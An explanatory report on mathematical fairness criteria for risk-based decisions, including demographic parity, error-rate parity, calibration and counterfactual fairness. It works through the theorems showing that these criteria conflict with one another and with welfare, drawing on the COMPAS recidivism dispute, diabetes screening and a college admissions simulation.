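# Mathematical fairness criteria as proxies for human values, and when fairness interventions cause harm

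## The fairness criteria and what they are meant to stand for

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether institutions treat people fairly when they use statistical predictions to make decisions. Banks predict who will repay a loan, courts predict which defendants will commit another crime, and colleges predict who will graduate. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria for such decisions. Each is a formula that a decision rule must satisfy, such as equal approval rates or equal error rates across races. Psychologists working on educational tests used similar formulas in the 1960s and 1970s. The modern literature began to grow quickly in 2016, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, after the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that many US states and localities use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica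 reported that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

A mathematical fairness criterion is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something people value but find harder to measure. People who care about fairness care about welfare, equal respect and repairing disadvantage, but a table of predictions and outcomes doesn't record any of these.

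### From a score to a decision

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to have some outcome, given what an institution knows about them. To turn scores into decisions, the institution usually picks a cut-off. If it uses the same cut-off for everyone and acts on each person whose estimated risk is above it, it is following a threshold rule. The right cut-off depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a court that considers the benefit of preventing a crime to be twice the harm of detaining someone. That court should detain defendants whose risk is at least 50%.

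A hypothetical court predicts whether each defendant would commit a new crime if released, and it detains those it flags as high risk. Each defendant falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix. The table shows the counts and resulting rates for two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (flagged, would reoffend) | 35 | 14 |
| False negatives (not flagged, would reoffend) | 15 | 6 |
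| False positives (flagged, would not reoffend) | 15 | 6 |
| True negatives (not flagged, would not reoffend) | 35 | 74 |
| Base rate (share who would reoffend) | 50% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |

In the formulas below, D = 1 means the court flags a person, Y = 1 means the person would reoffend, G is the person's group, and R is the person's risk score. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the court flags.

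### Criteria that limit disparities

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a much expanded version of the 2018 paper, sorts the criteria into two families. One limits the disparities that decisions produce between groups, and the other limits the influence of a protected trait, such as race or sex, on the decisions.

Demographic parity is the simplest member of the first family. It requires the same share of each group to receive the decision:

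P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The court flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails demographic parity. Some researchers accept a looser version in which one group's rate of favourable decisions must be at least 80% of the other's. The court fails that too, since it releases 50% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 0.625.

Defenders of demographic parity hold that all groups have an equal claim to what an institution distributes. In *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) loosely connect demographic parity with the philosopher John Rawls's broad ideal of equal opportunity, that people of similar ability and ambition should have similar prospects in life. The connection depends on the premise that differences in ability and ambition cancel out across whole groups. Even with that premise,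 an institution can easily satisfy the formula in bad faith. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out that a lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, so long as the percentages match. They also object that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ between groups.

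Error-rate parity compares mistakes instead. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who would not reoffend, and the false negative rate is the share missed among people who would. Parity means that one or both of these hold:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

The court satisfies the second condition, because it misses 15 of the 50 future offenders in group A and 6 of the 20 in group B, which is 30% in each group. It fails the first, because it jails 15 of the 50 people in group A who would not have offended (30%), but 6 of the 80 in group B (7.5%).

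Hardt and colleagues call the two conditions together "equalized odds". They also proposed a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which protects only the people with a good claim to the favourable decision. For example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Which error rate must be equal depends on what Y = 1 means. Hardt and colleagues use it for the good outcome, so equal opportunity means equal true positive rates. In the court example, Y = 1 is a crime, so the people with a claim to release have Y = 0, and equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. The same table therefore passes the test if the outcome is repayment and a flag means a loan, but fails it if the outcome is a crime and a flag means jail.

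Error-rate parity is usually taken to stand for an equal burden of mistakes across groups. Hardt and colleagues add that their criterion gives decision-makers an incentive to collect better data, because it shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to them. A perfect predictor always satisfies the criterion. Still, Barocas and colleagues call error-rate parity the hardest of the main criteria to tie rigorously to any moral notion. They argue only that wrongly denying someone liberty or opportunity is the graver kind of mistake, so the rate of that mistake roughly measures the burden on a group, and that a group with a heavy burden now may be worse placed later. Errors in the recorded outcome also distort this measure. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, arrest records have label bias, meaning an error in the recorded outcome that differs by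 group. A tool with equal error rates for arrests may then have quite unequal error rates for crimes.

Equal precision looks at the people the court flags and counts how many of them would in fact reoffend:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

This holds, because 35 of the 50 flagged people in group A and 14 of the 20 in group B would reoffend, which is 70% in both groups. A flag therefore means the same thing for a person from either group, but the absence of a flag does not, since 30% of the unflagged people in group A would reoffend, compared with 7.5% in group B.

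Calibration applies the same thought to every value of the score:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B), for every r

A stricter version of calibration also requires the observed frequency to equal r, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. The table records no scores, so we can't tell from it whether calibration holds. Suppose the court gives 0.7 to everyone it flags, 0.3 to the rest of group A and 0.075 to the rest of group B. These scores satisfy the strict version, and the court can use a single cut-off of 0.5 for everyone, but the false positive rates remain as unequal as before. Now suppose the court instead gives 0.5 to everyone in group A and 0.2 to everyone in group B. These scores are also calibrated, but they don't distinguish between defendants in the same group.

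Calibration expresses the idea that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks it is the only statistical criterion that fairness requires, since using a score with different evidential weight for two groups treats people differently because of their group. Lily Hu replies that everyone belongs to many groups, and that an imperfect score that means the same thing for Black and white people will mean different things for groups divided in some other way. When base rates differ, an institution generally cannot satisfy all of these criteria, which makes the choice among them matter more.

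In the cases so far, the decision has not affected the outcome. But admission to a college may change a student's chances of graduating, and for such cases Corbett-Davies and colleagues list variants of the criteria that use the outcome a person would have after a given decision. One of them, counterfactual equalized odds, requires the college to admit the same share of each race among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. Despite its name, it belongs with the criteria that limit disparities.

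### Criteria that limit the influence of a trait

Blinding means withholding the protected trait from the decision-maker. If x is everything else the decision-maker knows about a person, and d is the decision rule, then blinding requires

d(x, A) = d(x, B)

Withholding a trait such as race or sex from the decision-maker expresses equal treatment, the idea that two people who differ only in that trait should get the same decision. No confusion matrix can show whether this criterion holds, because the table above could have come from a court that never learned anyone's group or from one that consulted it in every case. Some versions also withhold information that correlates with the trait. It is hard to decide how much to withhold, because in a rich dataset almost everything correlates with the trait a little. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, another chapter of their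 book, that a model can combine many weak clues, such as the websites a person visits, into an accurate guess at the person's sex.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which blinding a model to race creates the unfairness it was supposed to prevent. An insurer wants to predict accidents, and aggressive drivers both have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. If the insurer includes race in a simple linear model, the model can subtract the part of the preference for red cars that is associated with race, leaving the part associated with aggression.

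Their alternative, counterfactual fairness, requires that a person would have received the same decision in a world where that person belonged to the other group:

P(D(A) = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(D(B) = 1 | X = x, G = A)

Here D(B) is the decision that a member of group A with observed characteristics x would have received as a member of group B. Computing it requires a causal model of how group membership affects everything else. The analyst infers the person's hidden background characteristics from the data, changes the group in the model, and then works out what the other characteristics and the decision would have been. The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only information that group membership does not causally affect. A related criterion, path-specific fairness, allows group membership to influence the decision through some causal paths but not others. A college might,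 for instance, accept the effect of race on test scores through actual preparation but not the effect through unequal schooling.

Counterfactual fairness is meant to stand for a stronger kind of equal treatment, one that doesn't hold against people the disadvantages they have because of their group. It requires a causal model that nobody can fully check, and an account of what it would mean to change a person's race while keeping them the same person.

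Calibration and counterfactual fairness don't fit neatly into either family. Corbett-Davies and colleagues don't give calibration its own family because in practice it is close to the opposite of blinding. Accurate scores that are allowed to use the protected trait tend to be calibrated, while scores that aren't allowed to use it tend not to be. In Broward County, Florida, for example, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute this gap to the score's omission of sex. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness.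 This would make the most ambitious criterion in one family essentially equivalent to the crudest in the other, but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

### Diagnostics and constraints

ProPublica used the false positive rate as a diagnostic. It measured the rate for an existing tool and took the gap between groups as a sign that something was wrong. A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have used error rates as a constraint by requiring pretrial risk tools to have equal rates across groups. Engineers can also build constraints into a tool. Hardt and colleagues describe how to adjust any trained predictor's cut-offs for each group, with some randomisation, until equalized odds holds.

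A fairness formula can be used as a diagnostic or as a constraint, and it may be fit for one use and unfit for the other. Suppose the invented court must equalise its false positive rates, which are 30% for group A and 7.5% for group B. It could raise the cut-off for group A until it jails only about 4 of the 50 people there who would not reoffend. It could also jail 18 more people from group B who would not reoffend, which raises that group's rate to 30% and helps nobody. Both courses satisfy the formula, though philosophers call the second one levelling down. The gap between the rates was worth knowing about as a diagnostic, but requiring the court to close it doesn't settle whether more or fewer people are jailed who would not reoffend, which is what matters most to the defendants.

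Diagnostics can disagree as well. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, arguing that a fair court should weigh the two mistakes the same way for everyone. That ratio is one to one in both groups of the table, so Hellman's test does not indicate unfairness, while ProPublica's does. Hellman treats an unequal ratio only as a sign of possible unfairness, since base rates affect it too. In *Classification*, Barocas and colleagues similarly recommend the criteria for revealing problems but warn against optimising for them without further thought. Corbett-Davies and Goel think the criteria are often ill-suited to either purpose.

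### Two questions, and what counts as harm

A fairness criterion can be a poor measure of what people value even before anyone enforces it. Barocas and colleagues observe that a bank that satisfies demographic parity, error-rate parity or calibration can continue to do so after half the would-be borrowers in one group stop applying for loans, even if the bank itself deterred them. The consequences of being flagged also matter. A higher false positive rate among Black inmates seems unfair if a flag means prison, but the same rate seems much less unfair if a flag means access to helpful services.

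Whether enforcing a criterion improves lives is a causal question, separate from how well the criterion defines fairness. A quota may define fairness crudely and still put people into jobs that improve their prospects, while a formula with a strong moral justification may lead a lender to pull out of a neighbourhood. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness encode the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, and calls for research on how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. Even the 2024 defence of counterfactual fairness concedes that admitting a disadvantaged applicant to college may not help them if they remain less likely to graduate than their classmates.

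In this report, an intervention harms a group if it was meant to help that group but leaves it worse off than it would have been otherwise. Losses to other people also matter in a full assessment, but they are a separate finding. Harm is difficult to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. Suppose a lender equalises its approval rates and defaults in the target group rise over the next two years. A recession may have contributed. More members of the group now have loans, so more of them can default, and some who repaid would otherwise have had no loan. Others might have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms. The rise in defaults is therefore not enough to establish whether the policy harmed or helped the group.

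How good a policy looks also depends on what it is compared with. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that policies satisfying the popular criteria are typically Pareto dominated, meaning that some other feasible policy does better on every goal under consideration. That is a serious objection to a policy, but the policy could still be a large improvement on what the institution did before.

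## Proofs that the criteria conflict with one another

The conflict between fairness criteria became widely known in 2016 through the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters obtained 2013 and 2014 COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for later arrests. The reporters treated any score above 4 on the 1-to-10 scale as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, and they counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table shows their results for 6,150 Black and white defendants.

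| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (higher risk, reoffended) | 1,369 | 505 |
| False negatives (low risk, reoffended) | 532 | 461 |
| False positives (higher risk, did not reoffend) | 805 | 349 |
| True negatives (low risk, did not reoffend) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

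Besides the gap in false positive rates that the previous section mentioned, COMPAS missed 48% of white reoffenders, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Northpointe found that among defendants with higher scores, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants went on to reoffend, which is nearly equal precision. The two sides also argued about statistical methods. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, for instance, defends including defendants with less than two years of records in one of its analyses. But Castro observes in *Just Machines* that both sides were right about the underlying facts.

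*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters built their dataset, which inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affects the precision figures, but it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

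### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' findings were connected. If a tool is equally precise for two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be the same for both groups. The proof uses only the definitions. For a group of N people with base rate p, FPR and FNR denote the false positive and false negative rates, PPV denotes precision, and TP and FP denote the numbers of true and false positives.

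1. Np people in the group would reoffend, and the tool flags all of them except the false negatives. So TP = Np × (1 − FNR).
2. Precision is the share of flagged people who would reoffend, so PPV = TP / (TP + FP). Rearranging gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The false positive rate divides the false positives by the N(1 − p) people who would not reoffend, so FPR = FP / (N(1 − p)).

Putting the first two lines into the third, N cancels and leaves

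FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The invented court in the previous section has a precision of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups, so the last two factors are the same for each group. Their product is 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.3. The first factor is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for group A and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for group B. The false positive rate must therefore be 30% for group A and 7.5% for group B. The court can make these rates equal only by changing its precision or its false negative rate in at least one group.

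The same formula helps explain the COMPAS figures. If COMPAS had been as precise for white defendants as it was for Black defendants, and had missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups, white defendants would still have had a lower false positive rate because of their lower base rate: about 27%, against 45% for Black defendants. By this calculation, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap that ProPublica found.

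The gap in false positive rates can still cause harm. Chouldechova shows that if a court gives a longer sentence to everyone above the cut-off, the average sentences of people who would not reoffend differ between groups by the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a higher-risk label added a year, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 11 weeks more on average than their white counterparts. Differences in criminal record do not fully explain the gap. After adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that the odds of a false positive were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

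The base rates are also less reliable than they look in the algebra, because they count arrests and police never identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of offenders from one group, label bias accounts for some of the difference in base rates, and for some of the difference in error rates that the identity seems to explain.

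### The theorem for risk scores

The identity concerns yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** scores match observed frequencies in each group, as in the strict version of calibration.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
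- **Balance for the positive class:** people who do have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are versions of error-rate parity for scores. The theorem states that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

The proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of people who would not reoffend and y the average score of people who would. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so each group must satisfy

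(1 − p)x + py = p

For the invented court, this gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 for group A and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 for group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so prediction must be perfect, with a score of 1 for everyone who would reoffend and 0 for everyone else. Any other pair of unequal base rates gives the same solution. If the base rates are equal, the two equations become one, and imperfect scores can satisfy it. The court could, for example, give everyone the base rate as their score, although these scores would not distinguish between defendants.

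In the previous section, this court's calibrated scores were 0.7 for everyone it flags, 0.3 for the rest of group A and 0.075 for the rest of group B. Among people who would not reoffend, the average score is 0.42 in group A and 0.12 in group B. No method can remove such differences while keeping the scores calibrated, unless it predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this also applies to human decision-makers, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own risk estimates would not avoid the problem.

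*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) sets out a general version of the result that also covers demographic parity. It states that when base rates differ, any two of demographic parity, error-rate parity and calibration conflict unless the score is perfect or useless. For example, if the court flagged 70% of future offenders and 30% of everyone else in both groups, it would flag 50% of group A and 38% of group B. To equalise these shares while keeping error-rate parity, it would have to flag future offenders and everyone else at the same rate, which it could do by drawing lots.

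Smola and Smola also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair. If the data for two groups differ at all, a model can pass every test on the list and fail another, even if base rates are equal. But this result counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible violation, including many that nobody would object to. It is a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness, but a weaker reason to think that a model is unfair when it passes several well-chosen tests.

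### What the theorems leave open

These results rule out satisfying all the criteria exactly. They don't imply that every gain on one criterion costs something on another. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, make this precise for scores that are calibrated across the whole population:

miscalibration between groups + imbalance between groups = mean squared error × difference in group shares

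The left side adds up violations of the three conditions in the theorem, with more weight where both groups are well represented. On the right, the mean squared error measures how inaccurate the score is. The last term is group A's share of the people who have the outcome minus its share of the people who don't. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the "total unfairness budget". If a bank finds better information about who will repay, its mean squared error falls and the budget shrinks, so the bank can reduce both kinds of violation at once. If it adjusts its scores without changing their accuracy, reducing one kind of violation increases the other.

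In experiments on the COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin found that standard bias-correction methods tended to reduce one violation while increasing another, and to increase the total because they made predictions less accurate. The total is a net figure, so a violation against one group can cancel a violation against the other, and it therefore doesn't measure harm. The link between accuracy and the total holds only for yes-or-no outcomes. For outcomes on a scale, such as the amount of a loan repaid, Elzayn and Goldin construct an imperfect score that satisfies all the conditions even though the group averages differ.

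A court can also combine calibrated scores with equal error rates if it gives up equal precision. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits this result to Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, and shows that equal precision and equal error rates can hold together when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. The invented court could have calibrated scores and equal error rates by using scores of 0.70 and 0.30 in group A, scores of about 0.37 and 0.10 in group B, and a cut-off of 0.35 for everyone. If it flags 38 people in group B, of whom 14 would reoffend, the scores are calibrated and both error rates are 30% in both groups. But 70% of the people flagged in group A would reoffend, compared with 37% in group B. This is the levelling down described in the previous section.

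### How close a decision rule can come

Few institutions need exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but their theorem doesn't set a threshold for "nearly". Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found in *The Possibility of Fairness* that if false positive rates, false negative rates and precision may each differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points, many combinations of these measures are possible when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by up to 20.

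They then looked for such combinations in five real datasets, covering school exams, loans, diabetes and US census data. For each pairing of an outcome with a trait such as sex or race, a computer searched for a selection of people that approximately satisfied all three constraints. It found at least one for 29 of the 32 pairings. Success depended on more than the size of the base-rate gap. On a German exam in Ukraine, where rural and urban students' base rates differed by 18 points and the overall rate was low, no selection worked. For long commutes in New York, racial groups' base rates differed by 21 points but were closer to 50%, and selections of between 5% and 55% of people worked.

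The search used everyone's actual outcome, which no bank or school has when it makes a decision. It shows that suitable selections exist, but a model has to find them from incomplete information, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model to do this. Many of the pairings were also easy cases, with base rates only a few percentage points apart.

COMPAS is a harder case, with a gap of 12 points. Chouldechova calculates that if precision had to stay equal, matching the false positive rates would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. A compromise is possible if precision can differ. The counts in the table show that, with the results for white defendants unchanged, a tool could have a false positive rate of 28%, a false negative rate of 52% and a precision of 64% for Black defendants, all within about 5 points of the figures for white defendants. But the tool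 would mark 38% of Black defendants as higher risk, whereas COMPAS marked 59%, so it would wrongly mark far fewer people and miss far more reoffenders. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the tolerance of 5 points doesn't take into account.

### Responses to the conflict

Relaxing the criteria is one of several responses, and it works best where the conflict is mild. A related response is to let a model pass some cases to a human. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey by a researcher who helped prove the 2016 theorem, explains that the model could then satisfy all the criteria on the cases it keeps, for example by keeping a set of people among whom the groups have equal base rates. The theorem still applies to the model and the human together, so the conflict remains across the full set of cases.

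Another response is to rank the criteria according to the decision. A judge who has to interpret a score needs calibration, while a defendant who would not reoffend is most at risk from a high false positive rate. When a flag brings help, such as tutoring for pupils at risk of failing, the false negative rate matters more, because it measures the share of those who need help but don't get it. Ranking works well when one mistake is clearly worse than the other. It is harder at a bail hearing, where one mistake jails someone who would have done nothing wrong and the other may leave someone the victim of a crime. The theorems don't settle which criterion to choose in such cases, so officials have to decide whose interests come first, as Amsterdam did when it chose among criteria for a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation.

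Some philosophers try to resolve the conflict by denying that all the criteria are about fairness. Hedden keeps only calibration, and Robert Long likewise holds that a fair procedure requires calibration and that differences in error rates don't affect whether it is fair. Hellman replies that calibration concerns what we should believe about people, whereas fairness concerns how we treat them. Castro rejects error-rate parity, calibration and counterfactual fairness, arguing that they track only formal fairness, the impartial application of rules, and that an impartially applied rule can still be biased. For example, a court that releases only people with few past arrests applies the same rule to everyone, but it carries any unfairness in the arrests into its decisions.

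If fairness requires only calibration, the theorems do not show a conflict within fairness. That would make the issue clearer, but Black defendants who would not reoffend would still face longer sentences on average. The court would still have to weigh that harm, even if it did not call it unfair.

The most far-reaching response is to change the institution instead of the score. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* discusses at length the work of Ben Green, who thinks that a focus on individual decisions is too narrow. Green wants reformers to first identify the inequalities behind a problem, then work out which reforms could reduce them, and only then ask whether an algorithm would help. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson similarly proposes treating a high risk score as a sign that someone needs support, and Bernard Harcourt argues that punishment should depend only on what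 people have done, which leaves no role for prediction.

The theorems still apply under these proposals. A model that predicts who needs support will also have unequal error rates or poor calibration when needs differ between groups. But its mistakes do less harm, because the people it flags get help instead of jail. Deeper reforms could also narrow the differences in base rates, and equal base rates are one of the two exceptions to the theorems.

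Getting such reforms adopted is difficult. Green concedes that deciding which hierarchies to dismantle, and how, is politically contested. A legislature can at least settle the question democratically for the courts, but a private lender may have neither the expertise to study social inequality nor any commercial reason to reduce it. While a reform is under way, judges still have to decide whom to release, and so have to choose between criteria.

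## Proofs that the criteria conflict with people's welfare

Satisfying a fairness criterion can make people worse off, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that it usually does. They work out which decision rule would serve people best, given the benefits and drawbacks of each decision, and prove that this rule almost always violates the popular criteria. Their two main examples are screening adults for diabetes, where a clinic can test everyone who would benefit, and admitting students to a college that has to turn most applicants away.

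### The threshold rule

A blood test for diabetes costs money and time, and it only helps people who turn out to have the disease. Let c be the cost of the test, b the benefit of early treatment, and r a person's risk of having diabetes. With probability r the person has diabetes and gains b − c from the test. With probability 1 − r the person doesn't have it and loses c. The expected gain is therefore

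r(b − c) − (1 − r)c = rb − c

This is positive when r is greater than c/b. If treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a test, the clinic should screen everyone whose risk is above 1/50, or 2%. The court in the first section reached its 50% cut-off in the same way.

If there are enough tests, a threshold rule gives each person the better option, so it also produces the largest total benefit. A clinic that departs from the rule will test some people who would be better off without a test or fail to test some who would be better off with one.

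Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race, using a national health survey of about 15,000 American adults. They set the risk cut-off for screening at 1.5%, based on medical researchers' recommendations. At that cut-off, a clinic would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, because diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%, compared with 9%). This violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates, since the clinic would also screen 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of white Americans without it.

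The clinic could screen 75% of each group by raising the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans, but this would make some people in both groups worse off and nobody better off. Asian Americans with a risk between 1.5% and 2.2% would miss a test that they could expect to benefit from. White Americans with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would get a test that isn't worthwhile for them.

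Equalising false negative rates has a similar effect. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, fitted a slightly different model to data from the same survey. With a cut-off of 1.5% for everyone, their clinic misses 1.7% of the white patients who have diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of the Asian patients who do. Cut-offs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both rates to 0.7%, but the clinic would then miss at least seven times as many Asian patients with diabetes as before.

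### Inframarginality

The single cut-off violates parity because the groups have different distributions of risk. Suppose a clinic screens everyone with a risk above 1.5%. In group A, 500 people have a risk of 1% and 500 have a risk of 4%. In group B, 800 people have a risk of 1% and 200 have a risk of 4%. The clinic screens everyone at 4% and nobody at 1% in both groups, but its false positive rate is 49% in group A and 20% in group B. The clinic could make the rates nearly equal by turning away 300 of the high-risk people in group A, but that would be a double standard, because it would still screen everyone with the same risk in group B.

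Whether an institution applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the cut-off. But error rates and approval rates are averages over everyone, including people far from the cut-off whose cases were never in doubt. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. It was familiar long before algorithmic fairness, because it also undermines statistical tests for discrimination in human decisions.

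Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for any cut-off strictly between 0 and 100% and almost every set of risk distributions, the best policy violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. "Almost every" means that if someone drew the groups' risk distributions at random from a smooth range of possibilities, the chance of drawing a set that allowed the best policy to satisfy either criterion would be zero. Parity is fragile because moving a few people in one group from just above the cut-off to just below it breaks an exact match.

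Taken alone, this theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it sets no minimum size for a violation. Two quantities that vary continuously are almost never exactly equal, and even a gap of a millionth of a percentage point would count. The theorem matters in practice because real groups often differ a lot, as they do in the diabetes data.

### What blinding does to the cut-off

A clinic might instead leave race out of the model and apply the 1.5% screening threshold to its risk estimates. But Asian Americans are more likely to have diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a race-blind model underestimates the risk of Asian patients and overestimates that of white patients. The table compares the true risk at which each policy would start screening people, according to Corbett-Davies and colleagues.

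| Policy | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off, model includes race | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Equal screening rates | 2.2% | 1% |
| Same cut-off, model omits race | about 3% | about 1% |

On these figures, ignoring race moves the clinic further from the best policy than equalising the screening rates does.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe two patients for whom the race-blind model would lead to the wrong decision. The model estimates a diabetes risk of about 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, so the clinic would not offer a test, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. It estimates a risk of 1.9% for a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, who would get a test even though the true risk is 1.3%. Overall, the model fails to recommend a test for nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit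 from one, and recommends an unnecessary test for about 9% of white patients.

In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) added waist size, family history, income, health insurance and several other facts about each patient to a race-blind model. The errors persisted, so this extra information did not make race unnecessary.

COMPAS has the same problem, because it ignores sex. In the 2023 analysis by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, about 55% of women and 65% of men with a score of seven reoffended, both higher than in the 2018 version. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a court that used the same cut-off for everyone would hold women to a stricter standard. A court that took sex into account could detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety. By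 2018, some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, had adopted separate tools for women.

If a protected trait adds information about risk, no policy that ignores the trait can be the best one. This result holds for any trait and any decision of this kind, but it doesn't show whether the loss from ignoring the trait is large or trivial.

### When places are scarce

Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a college that can't admit everyone who would benefit. The members of its admissions committee all want students who are likely to graduate and more students from a target group that has had fewer educational opportunities, but they disagree about how much weight to give each goal. A formal fairness criterion might seem like a neutral way to settle the disagreement.

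They tested this idea in a simulation with one million applicants and places for a quarter of them. A third of the applicants belong to the target group, whose poorer opportunities lower both their academic preparation and their test scores. The committee sees only each applicant's race and score, and uses them to estimate the applicant's chance of graduating.

Under the best policies, the committee ranks the applicants within each group and admits everyone above a cut-off, which may differ between groups. If the college rejected one applicant while admitting a weaker one from the same group, it could swap them and get a better-prepared class without changing its diversity. The committee can still argue about where to put the two cut-offs, because lowering one means raising the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on the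 other.

The researchers then worked out every policy that satisfies each of five causal criteria, including counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and counterfactual equalized odds. None of these policies was on the frontier. For each one, the college could choose another policy that admitted more students from the target group and a better-prepared class. Every member of the committee would prefer the alternative, whatever weight they gave to diversity. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, found the same pattern in an earlier simulation with 100,000 applicants.

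The result holds beyond the simulation. With two groups, the committee has two cut-offs to choose, and it must fill exactly a quarter of the places. Counterfactual equalized odds also requires the groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate, and equal rates among those who would not. Two cut-offs can meet these three conditions only by coincidence, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that such coincidences almost never happen, in the technical sense of "almost" used above.

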